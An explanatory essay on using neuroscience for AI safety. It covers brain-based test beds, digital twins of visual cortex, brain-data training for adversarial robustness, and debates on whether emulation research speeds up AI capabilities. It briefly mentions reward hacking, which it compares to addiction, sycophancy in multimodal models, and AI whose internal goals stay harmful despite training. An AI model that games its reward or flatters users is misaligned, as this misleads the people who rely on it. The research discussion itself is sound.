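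Copying only parts of the brain's design avoids the need for a complete emulation and a volunteer willing to be scanned. But it requires an understanding of how the brain works, which whole-brain emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing what to copy

Neuroscientists often describe the brain at three levels, following David Marr. The computational level is the problem the brain solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. A fly's compass, for example, keeps track of direction. Its procedure is to move a spot of activity around a ring, and its machinery is a particular set of neurons and synapses. An engineer could copy the procedure in a few lines of code and ignore the neurons.

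Mineault and colleagues think selective copying is easiest at the two upper levels. They expect a detailed simulation of everything to take many years and waste a great deal of computing. However, they warn that it is hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, so a project that ignores the brain's machinery might miss the detail that makes perception robust. They therefore recommend working at all three levels, and they favour projects that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do.

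Some of the brain's properties may be hard to separate. If the same mechanism makes people loyal to their friends and suspicious of outsiders, engineers can't copy the loyalty alone. Perception is an easier target because researchers can measure whether a network still recognises a cat in a noisy picture. Nobody has an equally simple measure of cooperation, which may be why most experiments so far are about vision.

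### Detailed models as test beds

An earlier agenda gave detailed brain models a supporting role in AI safety. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) proposed realistic simulations of the roundworm, fruit fly and zebrafish, each with a body and a virtual environment. AI researchers could then change the simulated nervous systems without having to keep them biologically realistic.

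Sarma and colleagues also suggested giving the simulated animals safety tests designed for AI agents. One tests for reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They compare this to addiction. Researchers could measure how easily different simulated species become addicted, then add a component to the simulated brain and see whether it helps.

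The other half of their agenda was to base an AI's goals on human psychology. They suggested dividing human values into reward systems shared by all mammals (such as care, play, fear and rage), specifically human versions of these, and the products of thought and culture. An AI that started with this knowledge might need fewer examples to learn what people want, and so make fewer harmful mistakes. Sarma and colleagues admitted that many findings in psychology and biology may not be reproducible, and they wanted to repeat the most important studies first.

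The animal models are not ready for the addiction test. The 2024 fly model has fixed connection strengths and no hunger, so it cannot become addicted to anything.

A more immediate use is to find out which mechanism produces a property. Suppose a model recognises objects in noisy pictures, and researchers suspect that inhibition between neighbouring neurons is responsible. They can remove the inhibition from the model and see whether the ability disappears, then add it to an ordinary artificial network and see whether the ability appears. Ten suspected mechanisms give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to test, which is practical on a computer but not in living animals. The fly researchers did something similar when they removed neurons from a simulated nerve cord until only three remained.

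Asimov Press likewise describes emulations as a tool for discovering nature's solutions to computing problems. But tests on an emulation can mislead researchers if the model is wrong. In the models of the crab's stomach circuit, the effect of removing a current could depend on the temperature and the other parameters. Researchers would have to repeat each test in many versions of a model before concluding that a mechanism was essential.

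*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* describes a detailed model of the mouse's primary visual cortex that was trained on five visual tasks, and reports robust, brain-like processing. After training, the model's neurons fired about four times a second on average, and the spread of their firing rates was closer than before to that recorded in mice. But the median strength of the inhibitory synapses had risen 160-fold, from 0.03 to 4.80 picoamps. The robustness may therefore owe as much to the training as to the mouse measurements used to build the model.

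### Digital twins of the visual cortex

A digital twin is a model trained on recordings to predict the activity of a particular brain or brain area. It is usually a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it matches the brain's responses but may produce them differently.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a model of neural activity on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. With a little extra training, it predicted neural responses in new mice. It also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus not in its training data, such as noise patterns. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about how these neurons respond.

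It is weaker evidence that the model works like a mouse's brain. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model is only a "partial digital twin" because it processes stimuli differently from the mouse. According to *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), the field has no systematic way to check which visual computations such models contain.

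Twins also work better in some brain areas than in others. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes twins of neurons in two parts of the monkey's visual cortex, V1 (the first stage) and V4 (a later one). The researchers kept only neurons whose predicted and measured responses correlated above 0.4, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4. At a correlation of 0.4, a twin accounts for 16% of the variation in a neuron's average responses, so the twins may model even some of the remaining neurons poorly.

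A twin can also have weaknesses that its brain lacks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tested brain models with small, deliberately chosen changes to images. Networks already made robust responded to these changes in a brain-like way, but standard networks did not. Using a twin to teach an AI would risk passing on the twin's errors as if they were the brain's.

### Training image networks on brain recordings

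The most direct test of selective copying is to train an image classifier on brain data and see whether it becomes harder to fool with adversarial examples. These are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, although a person might notice no difference.

Many tiny changes can have a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 150,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 1/255 in the worst direction shifts the total by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.015. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack.

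The ordinary defence is adversarial training. For each training image x with correct label y, a program searches for the most damaging change δ within a limit ε, and the developers adjust the network's weights θ to reduce the resulting error:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where no pixel changes by more than ε

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used mice instead. They showed mice natural images and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Real neurons respond differently each time they receive the same image, so the researchers trained a model to predict cleaner responses. From these they calculated how similarly the cortex responds to millions of pairs of images. They then trained a classifier with an added penalty:

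total error = classification error + λ · Σ (S_network(i, j) − S_brain(i, j))²

S(i, j) is the similarity between the responses to images i and j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the mouse's neurons respond almost identically to two images, the penalty pushes the network to do the same. Networks trained with this penalty became more robust to noise and adversarial attacks.

It is less clear how much the mouse data contributed, because any penalty that discourages sharp changes in a network's responses might help. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) compared recordings from monkeys with shuffled versions of the same data. Networks trained with either reached accuracies within 0.4% of each other, so the real data had no particular advantage in accuracy. The real data did make the network more robust to attacks than the shuffled data did, although the recordings covered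 only about 100 neurons in each anaesthetised monkey.

*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the similarities between images taken from brain recordings with ones computed from pixels, and this also improved robustness. In this case, neuroscience supplied a useful idea that engineers could apply without the recordings.

Recordings from people have had a small effect. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The networks became slightly but fairly reliably more robust. EEG blurs together the activity of very many neurons, so recordings of single cells might help more. *Monkey upload* reports improved robustness after aligning several stages of a network with neural data, whereas most earlier experiments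 had aligned only one.

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between adversarial training and copying the structure of V1. They added a fixed front end, based on measurements of V1 neurons, to a standard image classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked images from about 16% to 51%, nearly matching the 52% of an adversarially trained network. It also lost less accuracy on unaltered images, scoring about 72%, compared with 62% for the adversarially trained network and 76% for the original classifier. But the attacks were weaker than those in standard tests, and part of the benefit came from random noise that the front end adds to imitate real neurons.

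Defences of this kind need testing against attackers who know how they work. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one.

### Whether robust networks are more like brains

If brains are robust because of how they represent images, making a network robust by ordinary means should make it more brain-like. The evidence for this is mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than standard ones. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, later parts of the monkey's visual system, and found no improvement in the match. Networks trained in similar ways became more like one another, with a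 correlation of 0.69. They may have learned a shared solution that differs from the brain's.

The studies looked at different brain areas and used different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared many networks and found that robustness to attacks, not skill at recognising objects in unusual pictures, was the only measure that predicted how well a network matched neural responses to naturalistic images. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) summarises a study of 118 vision models in which the more human-aligned ones tended to be more robust, but the relation depended on how the researchers measured alignment. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) adds that a robust network need not sort objects as people do.

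Nobody has shown that training on brain data makes a frontier AI system safer. Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and a classifier that is hard to fool may still belong to a system with harmful goals. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* comes closest to addressing a wider safety problem. It reports that models that process images and text are less prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who insists on something false, if they resemble the early visual cortex. Measuring this resemblance requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial systems.

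People's judgements of which objects are similar are also an alternative to brain data, and they cost far less to collect than recordings from neurons. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* cites work in which aligning networks with these judgements improved their match to brain activity as well.

### The objection that AI would gain power before safety

Small effects are disappointing, but they are not dangerous. The main objection to copying the brain is about what would happen if it worked much better. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a complete emulation of a human could be very valuable. It argues that attempting one would probably still do harm:

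1. A whole-brain emulation needs many components, including models of different cell types, brain areas and learning processes. Some are much harder to get right than others.
2. Researchers will therefore master some components years before the rest. On the way they will produce partial emulations, or at least the knowledge needed to build them. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.
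3. A mind needs nearly all the human components to have human values, but it may need far fewer to be powerful.
4. AI developers are better than neuroscientists at turning a partial understanding of intelligence into a working system. They can replace the missing components with trained ones that are useful but not human.
5. Knowledge spreads through publications and staff, and even the news that something is possible helps competitors. A project large enough to finish would struggle to keep its results secret.
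6. Emulation research therefore does harm until it is almost complete, and most projects will stop before then.

The argument can be put as an inequality. Let q be the chance that a project finishes and B the benefit if it does. Let p be the chance that it gets far enough to help AI developers, and H the resulting harm. The project is worthwhile only if

q · B > p · H

A project must pass through the dangerous stage to finish, so p is at least as large as q. If p were 40% and q were 2%, the benefit would have to be more than 20 times the harm.

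Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, since partial models of worms, flies and mice already exist. Step 3 is plausible, because machine learning has produced capable systems without human values. Step 4 is the most doubtful, because the partial models have given AI developers little, although the essay argues that neuroscience has not progressed far enough yet. It mentions Flourish, a company that apparently has $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

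This objection applies more to selective copying than to whole-person emulation, because selective copying aims to produce components that work in an AI. Robust vision, for example, would make a self-driving car safer but would also make an autonomous weapon more effective. Mineault and colleagues prefer projects that add little capability, which partly answers the objection, but someone has to predict which projects those are.

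### The case for mapping the brain's drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that researchers can make this prediction for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He divides the brain into two systems. The cortex and a few other areas run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, which he considers the source of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives such as hunger, fear and the social instincts, and he believes human morality comes from these drives.

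He wants researchers to understand the drives first. If developers learned to build a brain-like learning algorithm before anyone knew how compassion worked, they could create a powerful AI without knowing how to make it care about people.

A wiring map should help with the drives much more than with the learning algorithms. In the cortex, it mostly shows what one animal has learned, and a single snapshot reveals little about how it learned. Researchers have also already studied the cortex heavily. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with specialised jobs. In his reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take hundreds of years, but a map could show researchers where to look first.

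Marblestone and Payne make a similar proposal in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Existing brain maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. The two argue that knowing how these structures work could help developers design an AI's reward function, the rule that determines which outcomes count as good during training. Developers now often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This shapes outward behaviour but may leave internal goals unchanged.

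Copying the brain systems that make people kind is the most promising version of selective copying for safety, because it aims at motives directly. It also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has found the circuit for compassion, and a reward function that makes people kind works together with human bodies, childhoods and learning rules, so the same function might not make an AI kind.

Byrnes disagrees with the essay less than it first appears. He agrees that a project to emulate a whole human would probably be harmful, and the essay expresses uncertainty about wiring maps alone. But the essay also expresses distrust of anyone who claims to speed up safety more than capability, arguing that earlier claims of that kind turned out badly. Byrnes answers that people should judge each case on its merits, since almost any useful safety research carries some risk of helping AI developers.

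### Whether brains still have anything to offer AI developers

The 2026 essay that calculated the cost of an emulated worker also estimated how much emulation research would speed up AI. It multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, about 3%, by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience funding that $100 million represents, about 7%:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

On these figures, $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day in total, though the essay's range is 0.2 to 4 days. The essay says this total is the same however far off advanced AI is, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more AI progress to contribute to but also makes the $100 million a smaller share of neuroscience funding over that time.

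The 3% is a judgement based partly on history. The essay lists 20 major innovations in machine learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the original idea of neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images. It finds no meaningful influence on 13, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The essay also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces a breakthrough that advances AI by five years. With the same 7% share, the expected speed-up is about 2.6 days, which is the average of a roughly 1 in 700 chance of a five-year jump and no effect the rest of the time. Someone who fears an early arrival of powerful AI might care more about that chance than about the average.

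A $100 million grant would not come close to paying for a human emulation, and the opponents are worried about projects that get much further. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, the $100 billion that Schons estimates for a first human connectome would speed up AI by more than two years. The effect probably would not grow proportionally, but an estimate for a $100 million grant cannot show that a much larger programme is safe.

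The main disagreement is about whether the brain still contains mechanisms that AI developers lack and could use. Byrnes and the harmful-research essay both say it does, and predict that anyone who understood how the cortex learns could soon build an AI more capable than people. The 2026 essay mostly assumes the brain has no such mechanisms left, because AI has advanced for years with little help from neuroscience.

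This assumption also affects the hoped-for benefits. A commenter on the harmful-research essay argued that AI companies are improving their systems so quickly that leaks from emulation research would hardly matter. The author replied that supporters of emulation can't rely on this argument. For an emulated person to do something decisive that AI cannot, the human brain must have an ability that AI lacks, and emulation research would put that ability into a computer where others could copy it. If the brain has no such ability, the danger is small, but an emulated person would also have little to add beyond trustworthiness.

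Selectively copying human motives partly avoids this dilemma. Byrnes argues that developers do not need to understand human drives to build a powerful AI, so research on these drives can improve safety without adding much capability. The harmful-research essay questions whether such research can succeed without addressing how intelligence works, because values may change as a mind becomes more capable.

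The experiments on image networks suggest that copying the brain's responses gives AI developers little they cannot get by other means. But Byrnes and the essay's author are worried about the brain's way of learning, and recordings of a mouse looking at pictures reveal very little about that. A more relevant experiment would put a learning rule measured in cortex into an artificial network and compare it with standard training on the same data and computing power. If the biological rule performed clearly better, the experiment could confirm the danger, but it would also help to create it by giving AI developers a strong reason to adopt the rule.
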